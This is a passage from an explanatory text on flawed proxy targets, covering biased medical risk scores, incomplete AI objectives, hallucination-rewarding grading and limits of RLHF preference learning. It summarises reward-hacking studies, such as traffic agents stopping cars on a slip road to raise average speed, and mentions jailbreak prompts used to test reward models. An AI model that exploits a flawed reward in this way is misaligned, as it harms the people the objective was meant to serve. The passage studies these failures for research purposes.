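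A separate simulation gave a larger figure. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new score would be unlikely to raise the share that much, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, whereas a model has to predict them.

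Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the patients enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

The manufacturer worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with health. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, while HealthExec reports an 84% reduction.

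A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so poor access to care could lower this target too. Whether a label is biased also depends on its use. The original score would have suited an insurer that only wanted to forecast its spending. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since the programme was partly meant to save money, but they argue that cost was a poor guide to who needed help.

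### When an extra input makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding variables can make a risk score worse when its target is a proxy. People who build these scores often include every variable they have because they expect training to ignore the useless ones.

The main example is a score that helps judges decide whether to detain someone after an arrest. Judges want to know whether the person will commit another crime, but the records show only whether police arrested the person again. Arrests depend on the person's behaviour and on how heavily police patrol their neighbourhood.

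A simplified version shows how an accurate extra input can do harm. Let b be a person's tendency to offend and z the level of policing where they live, and suppose the two are unrelated. The number of arrests in any year is

arrests = b + z + chance

where each term is a deviation from its average and has a variance of 1. Let a be last year's arrests. Someone with a long arrest record in a heavily policed area has probably offended less than someone with the same record elsewhere, because the policing explains some of the arrests. The best estimate of the person's tendency to offend is therefore (a − z)/2. But the heavy policing will also continue next year, which adds z to the expected arrests and makes the best prediction (a − z)/2 + z = (a + z)/2.

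A model with the right target would therefore lower the score of a person in a heavily policed area, while a model trained to predict arrests would raise it. The table shows the results with unlimited data.

| Inputs | Target in training | Correlation with next year's arrests | Correlation with tendency to offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | Arrests | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Past arrests and policing | Arrests | 0.71 | 0.41 |
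| Past arrests and policing | Tendency to offend | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Adding the level of policing makes the score better at predicting arrests and worse at identifying people likely to offend. An ordinary test on held-back records would show only the improvement in predicting arrests. The same measurement gives the best score of all when the target is right.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition for when a model that is linear in an extra input predicts the true outcome better without it. This happens if, among people with the same values on all the other inputs, the extra input rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. It also happens if the extra input rises or falls with the proxy but is unrelated to the true outcome. If the proxy instead differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, extra inputs generally help.

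Analysts can calculate how an input relates to the proxy, but usually not how it relates to an outcome nobody recorded, so they have to rely on outside knowledge, as the agronomist did when she judged how soil might affect her estimate. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest recording the true outcome for a small group. A group too small to train a model on may still be large enough to show which inputs do harm.

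They tried their method on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. The true rate of offending was unknown, so they simulated it under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the level of policing improved the score if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than others with the same age and record. Including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend again. The better choice therefore depends on an assumption that the experiment cannot test.

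The health data provide a more direct test because they include both cost and illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a public version of the hospital dataset, with artificial values that approximate the original ones. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and another with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model left out past costs, age, sex and race. However many places the programme had, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients. Past costs help to predict future costs partly because they reflect access to care, which a measure of need should ignore.

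Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in 'Kitchen Sink' Approaches to Data* (2024) describes the problem as too much data. More precisely, the models had too many variables for the target they were given, and removing patients from the dataset would not have helped.

### Pushing a proxy to its limit

A risk score predicts an outcome, whereas many AI systems act to raise a score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens when that score includes only some of the things people value. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only J of them, where J is less than L. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising indefinitely. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its proxy objective as far as possible.

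For example, suppose a village has 10 units of water a day and uses a units for irrigation and b for drinking, so a + b = 10. The villagers' utility is ln a + ln b, which means that each extra unit for either use matters less than the one before, and that having no water for either use is disastrous. The objective of an automatic controller is to maximize a.

| Irrigation, a | Drinking water, b | Utility |
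|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the controller starts at a = 2, the villagers benefit at first, so the proxy would seem to work. Past a = 5, every gain in the proxy makes them worse off, and utility falls without limit as a approaches 10. More data on pumps and soil would only help the controller approach a = 10 sooner.

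Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove when optimising an incomplete proxy must end this badly. Their condition is that, for every level of utility, the possible states of the world that reach at least that level form a *compact* (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, full optimisation will push utility below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy counts, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. If the condition does not hold, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this result.

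Small changes to the village example show why both parts matter. If a valve reserved one unit for drinking, the controller would have to stop at a = 9, and utility would fall only to 2.20. If the villagers cared only about total water use, their utility would be a + b, which equals 10 however the controller divides the water, so the proxy would do no harm.

The model also assumes that reducing an omitted attribute always allows more of a counted one. In a real village, the people who tend the crops need to drink. A controller that planned far enough ahead would keep them alive for the sake of the irrigation, even though its objective omits drinking water. But it would give them only enough water to keep them working, and only for as long as the irrigation depended on them.

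### Limiting the impact or updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. One is to make the controller leave the omitted attributes as they are. Suppose the village starts with 2 units of water for irrigation, 5 for drinking and 3 unused. A controller that must keep drinking water at 5 can use the spare water to raise irrigation to 5, which increases utility from 2.30 to 3.22. If all the water is already in use, it can't raise irrigation at all. The controller also needs a way to avoid affecting attributes that its designers never listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult.

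The other remedy is for the person to check the results regularly and change the proxy. At each check, the person selects the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the extra utility from a small increase divided by the resources the increase uses. In the village, the sensitivity of irrigation is 1/a and that of drinking water is 1/b. At a = 2 these are 0.5 and 0.125, so the controller should increase irrigation. At a = 5 they are equal, and the villagers should switch the controller off.

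This works only if the controller wastes nothing. Otherwise it might give up most of the drinking water for a tiny gain in irrigation, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at the start. The controller must also act slowly enough for the villagers to respond. If it could move 7 units of water between checks, it would go from a = 2 to a = 9 before anyone could stop it, and utility would fall from 2.77 to 2.20.

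The two remedies can also be combined. At each check, the person gives the robot an objective that includes both the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one against the other while leaving the rest unchanged. Repeating this brings the world closer and closer to the best possible state, but it works only if the assumptions behind both remedies hold. Updating the proxy also requires new measurements. The villagers have to see how much drinking water is left, and they have to be able to change the controller's objective.

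### More capable agents with the same proxy

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports an early systematic test of whether more capable agents do more damage when they are trained on a flawed proxy. The study used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Exploiting a flaw in that reward is called *reward hacking*.

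Pan and colleagues created nine proxy rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID-19 response, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, then measured performance on a "true" reward they had defined separately. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the number of parameters in their networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the setting.

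The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of these, it dropped sharply once the network reached a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short journey times, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge with little disruption, while larger ones learned to stop on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway could keep moving. The average speed rose, but so did the average journey time, because some cars never got onto the motorway.

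A sudden change like this is hard to predict from the results of smaller networks. A positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward does not guarantee safety either, since Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in only one of their traffic cases. In the village, too, irrigation and utility rise together until a = 5.

Better information also failed to help in the COVID simulation. The proxy reward included infections and the severity of restrictions but left out the political damage restrictions cause. When Pan and colleagues increased random testing, the agent had more accurate information about the epidemic, but it earned about the same proxy reward and a slightly lower true reward.

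In the other four cases, greater capability did not lower the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while firing as little as possible, but the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew the plane better and passed more checkpoints, so they also scored more points.

The number of failures depends partly on what the researchers called the true reward. In the glucose simulation, the proxy was the patient's medical risk and the true reward was based on the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. That is a failure for a patient who can't afford the insulin, but many other patients would be pleased with the result.

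Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector they reported performed poorly on at least one task. Their simulations used networks that are small by today's standards. The results show that greater capability can turn a useful proxy into a harmful one, but not how often this happens in practice.

### How much a designer would have to specify

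In a theoretical paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's wishes a safe objective would need. They study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an AI system for curing a disease without knowing how to cure it. But they also leave the agent free to use methods the designer would never allow.

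Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective. They are concerned about an extremely capable agent pursuing a fixed objective. Under the conditions they set out, a safe objective would have to contain an enormous amount of information about the designer's true preferences.

If a designer sends a message of k bits and the agent builds its objective from that message, the objective cannot contain more than k bits of information about the designer's preferences. This limit applies whether the message is computer code or a set of human choices used to train a reward model. Disagreement among raters and a bias towards long answers would create further problems, but the limit would apply even without them.

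More data about people's preferences could therefore help in principle, unlike more records of patients' costs. But Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount needed would be impractically large for a sufficiently capable agent in a complex environment.

In their model, incompetent agents are safe. A program that made random changes to an electricity grid's software would probably never get one accepted, but a capable program could do serious damage while pursuing a slightly wrong measure of reliability. Marklund and colleagues show that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount can both prevent catastrophe and produce valuable results, much as the village does best if the controller stops at a = 5.

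An especially important assumption is that the objective contains no information about the particular environment in which the agent will work, beyond what it reveals about the designer's preferences. A designer who watches the agent and corrects the objective breaks this assumption, so the result is compatible with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's case for repeated updates. Whether updates would be enough depends on whether people notice the damage and can act before it becomes irreversible.

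### Grading that rewards a guess

Language models are an example where the missing value is easy to write down. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that many tests of these models encourage confident falsehoods because a correct answer scores one, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it.

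Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always answers, it gets about 68 right and 32 wrong. If it admits when it doesn't know, it gets 60 right and none wrong. A test that counts only correct answers gives the higher score to the model that guesses, and adding a thousand more questions of the same kind wouldn't change that. Developers who choose or train models to do well on such tests will tend to favour guessing.

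The remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let a correct answer score 1, "I don't know" score 0 and a wrong answer score −k. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p)

which is greater than zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives

k = t/(1 − t)

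| Minimum confidence, t | Penalty for an error | Score of the model that always answers | Score of the model that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 36 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −28 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −220 | 60 |

The penalty reduces wrong answers by making the model output "I don't know" more often, but it adds no new knowledge. A penalty that is too high would make the model decline questions it could probably answer. The right threshold depends on the use. A novelist looking for ideas may welcome a guess that would be dangerous in a prescription. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions.

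The formula also depends on the model having a good estimate of its own chance of being right. A model that is 90% confident but correct only 60% of the time would still answer when t is 75%, and would lose 0.6 points per question on average. A longer answer, such as a biography, may contain 30 true statements and 2 false ones, and someone has to decide how to grade it before any penalty can apply.

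### Adding the cost of errors after training

Putting something people care about into the training objective can make the results worse. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) reports two applications in which it did.

Autor and colleagues' main example is diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. Missing a case can be fatal, while a false alarm is mostly an inconvenience. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, developers often build this into training by giving examples of pneumonia 99 times as much weight as other examples. The researchers compared that approach with training the model normally and then adjusting its predicted probabilities.

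If q is the probability of pneumonia before the adjustment and there are only two possible diagnoses, the adjusted figure is

99q/(99q + 1 − q)

The adjustment turns a probability of 1% into 50%, so choosing the diagnosis with the higher adjusted figure means treating anyone whose original probability, q, is above 1%. Treatment is worthwhile above that threshold because the expected harm of missing the disease, 99q, exceeds the expected harm of a false alarm, 1 − q.

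Autor and colleagues trained each model five times and judged both methods by the weighted penalty, which gives errors on pneumonia 99 times the weight. Ordinary training with a later adjustment gave an average penalty of 0.749, about 7% lower than the 0.805 for weighted training. The adjusted method also did better on average for three other chest conditions and in two tests on everyday photographs, where they gave extra weight to pictures of cats or maple trees.

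The effect on decisions was smaller. The researchers' measure of the value of the diagnoses rose by 5.8% for pneumonia, but did not change on average for an enlarged heart or for infiltration, a type of shadow on the lung. For the cat photographs, the penalty fell by 27%, but the value of the classifications rose by only 0.1%.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating what a model learns from how it uses that knowledge. Heavy weights correctly make the model report pneumonia more readily, but they can also reduce the benefit of learning to tell X-rays apart. With a weight of 99, the best output is about 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance, so training gives little reward for distinguishing the two. Ordinary training rewards that distinction much more, and what the model learns may also help with cases near the 1% threshold.

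Autor and colleagues think weighted training could still work better where the early stages of learning are easy, because in theory it can give a stronger incentive to learn when probabilities are already very close to zero or one. They tested only two types of data and concentrated on a weight of 99.

The adjustment works because how bad an error would be doesn't affect whether a patient has pneumonia. Training on the standard loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, rewards the model for reporting the true probability. The hospital can then set a treatment threshold that reflects its own values. If it later decides that a missed case is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it can raise the threshold from 1% to 1/21, or about 4.8%, without retraining the model. If the probabilities are systematically too high or too low, it can correct them using a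 sample of diagnosed cases.

No such adjustment can turn the predicted medical costs into a reliable measure of need. Two patients with the same predicted cost may have different needs, but they will fall on the same side of any threshold applied to both. The hospital could set different thresholds for Black and White patients, but it would need health records to know how far apart to set them. Even then, it would overlook differences in access to care within each group.

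A language model's training can leave out the penalty for errors if the developer can obtain a reliable probability that each answer is correct, because a program can then withhold answers whose probability falls below any chosen threshold. But a test that marks answers only as right or wrong gives no credit for an accurate probability, so a model trained on such marks may not provide one. The developer would then have to reward accurate confidence during training, or check the model's answers to learn how often it is right.

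## When human feedback depends on something the reward model cannot see

A hospital with health records can use them to replace medical cost with a better target. Chatbot developers usually have no record of how good each answer is, so they ask people to compare answers and train a reward model on the choices. Those choices depend partly on information the reward model isn't given, such as who made them and what instructions that person was following.

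### From choices to scores

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward model learns from these choices to assign a score, r(x, y), to each answer y to a prompt x. Further training then teaches the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The usual formula connecting scores to choices is called the *Bradley-Terry model*:

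P(y chosen over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance, and with a gap of 3, it has a 95% chance. Conversely, if an answer wins a share p of its comparisons with another, its score must be ln(p/(1 − p)) higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

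Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the formula assumes roughly consistent preferences, so that someone who prefers answer A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. People sometimes violate this assumption.

The formula also gives each answer a single score, whoever is judging it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, the day of the week and lapses of judgement. Developers usually pool anonymous comparisons from many people, so nearly every reward model has some hidden context.

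### A small minority with a lot at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else.

Let answer A include the grant and answer B leave it out. Suppose that 80% of students prefer B by 1 unit of utility, 20% prefer A by 10 units, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. On average, A is better by

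0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

B is the worse answer, but it wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or 1.39. With 1,000 comparisons, a typical 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from 1.23 to 1.54. With 100,000, it runs from 1.37 to 1.40. More of the same data therefore gives a more precise estimate of the 80% win rate and more confidence in the worse answer.

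Now suppose the 20% prefer A by only 1 unit. B is then better by 0.6 on average, but every student makes the same choices as before, so the data are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to prove that no algorithm can always rank answers by average utility from such comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that maximising average utility can favour the people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous. A developer might reasonably prefer to let the majority decide, but ordinary reward modelling does not reliably do that either.

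### Why the ranking follows Borda count

An option's *Borda count* is its average win rate against all the options, including itself, which counts as a tie. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options by Borda count, assuming that every pair is compared equally often and that the model can give each option any score.

The proof uses the fact that at the best-fitting scores, a small change in any one score no longer improves the fit. For option a, this means that

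Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where each sum runs over the other options c, and p(a, c) is the share of people who choose a over c. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a actually gets, counting one comparison with each rival. A higher score always means more predicted wins, because σ rises with the gap. The option with the higher score must therefore also have more actual wins, and so a higher Borda count.

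In one of the paper's examples, 60% of people value option X at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option Y has a value of 3 for 90% of people, including everyone who likes X, and a value of 1 for the rest. Everyone values option Z at 2.

| Option | Average utility | Chosen over X | Chosen over Y | Chosen over Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Y | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
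| Z | 2 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

X has the highest average utility and beats both Y and Z, but the reward model ranks Y first because Y beats Z by a wide margin. Without Z, the model would rank X first.

This gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who likes X best could help it by claiming to prefer Z to Y. If slightly more than a tenth of all raters did so, X would come first.

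The error here is partly visible in the data. The fitted scores imply that X beats Y in about 46% of comparisons, but X wins 60%. A developer who noticed this mismatch could switch to a model that predicts the result for each pair instead of giving each option one score. The grant example has no such mismatch, because a score gap of 1.39 reproduces the 80% exactly.

Asking people instead to rate each answer's utility on a common scale would help in both cases. The score with the smallest average squared error would then be the mean rating, which would put A ahead of B by 1.2 and X ahead of Y, even if the developer never learned who gave which rating. Ratings are a new measurement because they record how much people care. They work only if people use the scale in the same way and do not exaggerate.

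Some hidden context is harmless even when the feedback consists only of people's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks options by their average utility if the hidden context adds independent random variation to each option's utility, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. Omitted-variable bias disappears for a similar reason when the omitted factor is unrelated to the recorded inputs.

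### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context that nobody recorded. Their method, *distributional preference learning*, changes the reward model's output from one score to a probability distribution over possible scores. In one version, each answer has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

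Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the standardised gap into a probability. Another version spreads the probability over ten fixed scores. The spread represents disagreement between judgements, so it need not shrink as the data grow.

They tested the method on a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful and honest of two chatbot answers in one part of the data, and the less harmful one in the other. When a reward model is trained on both parts, its input doesn't include which criterion the raters used.

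The criterion was not an input to the models, but in the original dataset they could usually infer it from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the rest of the input does not reveal the hidden context.

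They then tested the reward models on responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a chatbot break its safety rules. Each of the 187 prompts had one safe and one harmful response.

| Reward model | Training data | Scores the harmful response higher | Picks the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
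| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, judged by its mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, judged by its lowest 1% | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten fixed scores, judged by their mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten fixed scores, judged by their lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The new models did slightly worse than the standard one when the researchers used only the mean of each response's score distribution. The improvement came from judging each response by the score at the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises responses that are good by one criterion and bad by the other. Judged this way, the ten-score version favoured harmful responses about half as often as the standard model, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

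The method also calculates r², the share of the variation in a dataset's scores that the text explains. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. The ten-score version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same datasets. A fall in r² is therefore a useful warning, but no single value marks the point at which hidden context becomes a problem, since 0.53 was the result for the combined data in the normal version and for the harmlessness data alone in the ten-score version.

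Detecting disagreement doesn't reveal its cause. In the grant example, any means and spreads that give a standardised gap of 0.84 fit the data in the normal version, because Φ(0.84) is 80%. They all put the mean of B above the mean of A, so the model still gets the average preference backwards. Judging answers cautiously, by their lowest 1%, could even make this worse. If the model correctly gave the grant information a wide spread because students disagree about it, that information would be pushed further down.

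### What a split vote can mean

Even an evenly split vote is ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares three situations in which each of two answers wins half the time. People may have no stable preference, they may belong to two firmly opposed camps, or they may think neither answer is better and pick one because the form requires it.

| Situation | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | People abstain if allowed |
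|---|---|---|---|
| No stable preference | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two opposed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither answer seems better | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer could average out the noise in the first situation, offer the two camps different answers in the second, and ask for more detail in the third. But Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices are not enough to distinguish these situations, because such choices determine only the average direction of preference.

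Asking the same person twice reveals how much of the disagreement is stable. If the answers are coded as +1 and −1, and τ is the variance between people in their average answer, then

disagreement between different people − disagreement of a person with themselves = τ/2

An option to abstain reveals separately how many people have no preference to report. With both kinds of data, all three quantities are identifiable. This result assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given their underlying preferences. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it would look more certain than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data that matched their assumptions.

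In the grant example, two different students would disagree 32% of the time, while a student asked twice would never change their answer. Asking students repeatedly would therefore show that a stable minority wants the grant information, but not how much that minority cares.

### What anonymous choices can cost

Choices contain some information about strength of preference if people choose less consistently when they care less. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study the limits of this information. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A larger β means more consistent choices.

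They measure a method by its *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility available and the average utility that the method achieves. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited people. At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so the best option could be about 2.5 times as good as the result.

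The proof constructs a population whose choices don't show which option is best on average. For β = 5, suppose that about 2.5% of people value option a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. When a is compared with another option, the minority nearly always picks a, and the majority picks the other option slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so choices between any two options split 50:50. Option a has an average utility of about 0.025, compared with less than 0.01 for any other, but a method given only these even splits cannot tell which option is a.

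The limit arises because σ is steep near zero and flat further out, so a very strong preference raises a person's chance of choosing an option less than proportionally. If the probability of a choice rose linearly with utility, counting choices would be enough to find the best option.

RLHF does worse than this limit. When nothing restricts how far training can move the chatbot, its distortion is at least about β for large β, roughly double the minimum. When the chatbot must stay close to its original behaviour, as is usually the case in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no permitted rival mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. It reaches the minimum in both settings using the same comparisons as RLHF, so changing the objective removes only part of the loss.

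These are worst cases, and an ordinary population may lose much less. The proof that the limit holds for every possible method also assumes that each person makes only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues note that with two or more comparisons per person, an elaborate method might find option a from patterns in one person's choices. They show that the limit still applies to RLHF, Nash learning and a broad class of other standard rules.

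### Recording who made each choice

Gölz and colleagues point out that if a developer knows which comparisons came from the same person, enough repeated comparisons would reveal that person's utilities, apart from an added constant. A student who prefers B by 1 unit would choose it 73% of the time, while one who prefers A by 10 units would almost never choose B.

This assumes that inconsistent choices reliably indicate a weak preference. But a tired rater may be inconsistent about something important, and a careful rater may always pick the answer with better punctuation even if they care little about it. If the students always choose what they prefer, as in the original example, knowing who they are would show which students want the grant information but not how strong their preferences are.

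A developer that knows what types of user there are may not need to track individuals. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies this option for methods that train the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It reports that a little information about raters gives some improvement, and that feedback from every type of user makes it possible to learn the best policy for the average user. The method that achieves this uses only the comparisons on which all the types agree.

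Throwing away disagreements may seem a strange way to represent everyone, but it follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. The odds that one person chooses A over B are e raised to the power of that person's utility gap. If people choose independently, multiplying their odds adds their gaps, so

P(all choose A)/P(all choose B) = e^(sum of the gaps)

Suppose four students on a panel prefer B by 1 unit and a fifth prefers A by 10. The gaps add up to 6 in A's favour, an average of 1.2 per student. Unanimous votes for A are therefore about 400 times as common as unanimous votes for B. But only about one panel in 190 is unanimous, so the method needs a lot of data.

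### Rankings and varied users

Rankings of three or more answers can reveal different types of people even when nobody records who gave each ranking. Suppose two groups rank a short, a medium and a long answer. In the first group, half the people always prefer shorter answers and half always prefer longer ones. In the second, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair of answers splits 50:50 in both groups, but nobody in the first group ranks the medium answer first, while a third of the second group does.

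Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that such comparisons of three answers are necessary. Raheja and Pochhi's survey summarises the result: when raters differ, pairwise choices cannot identify the distribution of their preferences, so rankings of at least three responses are needed. Turning rankings into utilities still requires a model of how people choose. If students always rank answers by preference, their rankings don't show how strongly they prefer one answer to another.

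Even with names attached, the users must differ in the right ways. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies chatbots that adapt to each user. He assumes that a user's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of features that all users share:

reward = λ₁ × feature 1 + λ₂ × feature 2 + …

The chatbot must learn both the features and each user's weights, λ. If every user cares about brevity exactly twice as much as warmth, the chatbot can learn only that one combination of the two from their choices. Users who weigh brevity and warmth differently provide the missing overlap, much as the randomised simulations did for ocean temperature and carbon dioxide.

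Kang's condition requires users' weights to vary in every direction that could change which answer is best. If it holds, a simple learner's total loss from poor recommendations stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs; otherwise, the total keeps growing for every learner in a broad class. The theorem assumes a finite set of identified users and a clear gap between each user's best answer and the next best. Kang suggests the condition may explain why experiments conflict, with some finding that personalised models did no better than ordinary ones.

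### Assumptions in place of new data

A developer who cannot collect more information can make an assumption about how preferences vary. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so deviations above the average are as common as equally large deviations below it. Under this assumption, whichever of two answers wins most comparisons also has the higher average utility.

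The standard loss function does not make full use of this fact, because it fits the model to how often each answer wins. Aouad and colleagues show that under certain conditions, this gives the least influence to people with the strongest preferences, because each person's weight depends on p(1 − p), where p is the person's probability of choosing one of the answers. That product is 0.25 for someone who is undecided between two answers and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same answer 99% of the time.

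The sign estimator replaces the standard loss with one that counts only whether the higher-scoring answer was chosen, so the best scores are those that agree with the most choices. In the example with options X, Y and Z, this loss would rank them correctly by average utility, with X first, Y second and Z third. The comparisons already contained enough information for that ranking, and only the objective had to change.

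Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated users based on real people, without making their preferences symmetric. Its estimate of the average preference's direction was off by 41 degrees, compared with 63 for the standard method. It disagreed with the population's true average preferences on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for the standard method. However, the estimates improve slowly with more data. For utilities that are weighted sums of known features, the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons.

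The assumption fails in the grant example. Most students slightly prefer B and a few strongly prefer A, so the sign estimator would choose B as well. Anonymous choices can't reveal this failure, because the choices would be the same if the minority's preference were weak.

### Preferences or mistakes

All these methods assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what behaviour reveals without that assumption. They treat behaviour, π, as the product of a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is how the person turns wants into actions:

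p(R) = π

Observers see only a person's behavior, the policy π. A chess player who loses every game may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Reversing both the reward (what the player wants) and the planner (how the player turns that into moves) leaves every move the same, so recordings of more games cannot show which explanation is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler explanation does not help. Any description of a person's behaviour can be turned into a reward for behaving in exactly that way, with a planner that pursues it perfectly. The reward and planner together are only slightly more complex than the description, and they imply that the person never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions about what counts as a preference or an error, which observation alone cannot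 supply.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that, by similar reasoning, physicists could not separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. He argued that simplicity might therefore be enough. His objection challenges the general argument but doesn't provide a working method for finding a person's preferences.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to learn both how simulated people planned and what they wanted. The method still required a starting assumption, such as that people are close to rational or that their goals are known on some tasks. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong one, but the network only approximated planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit.

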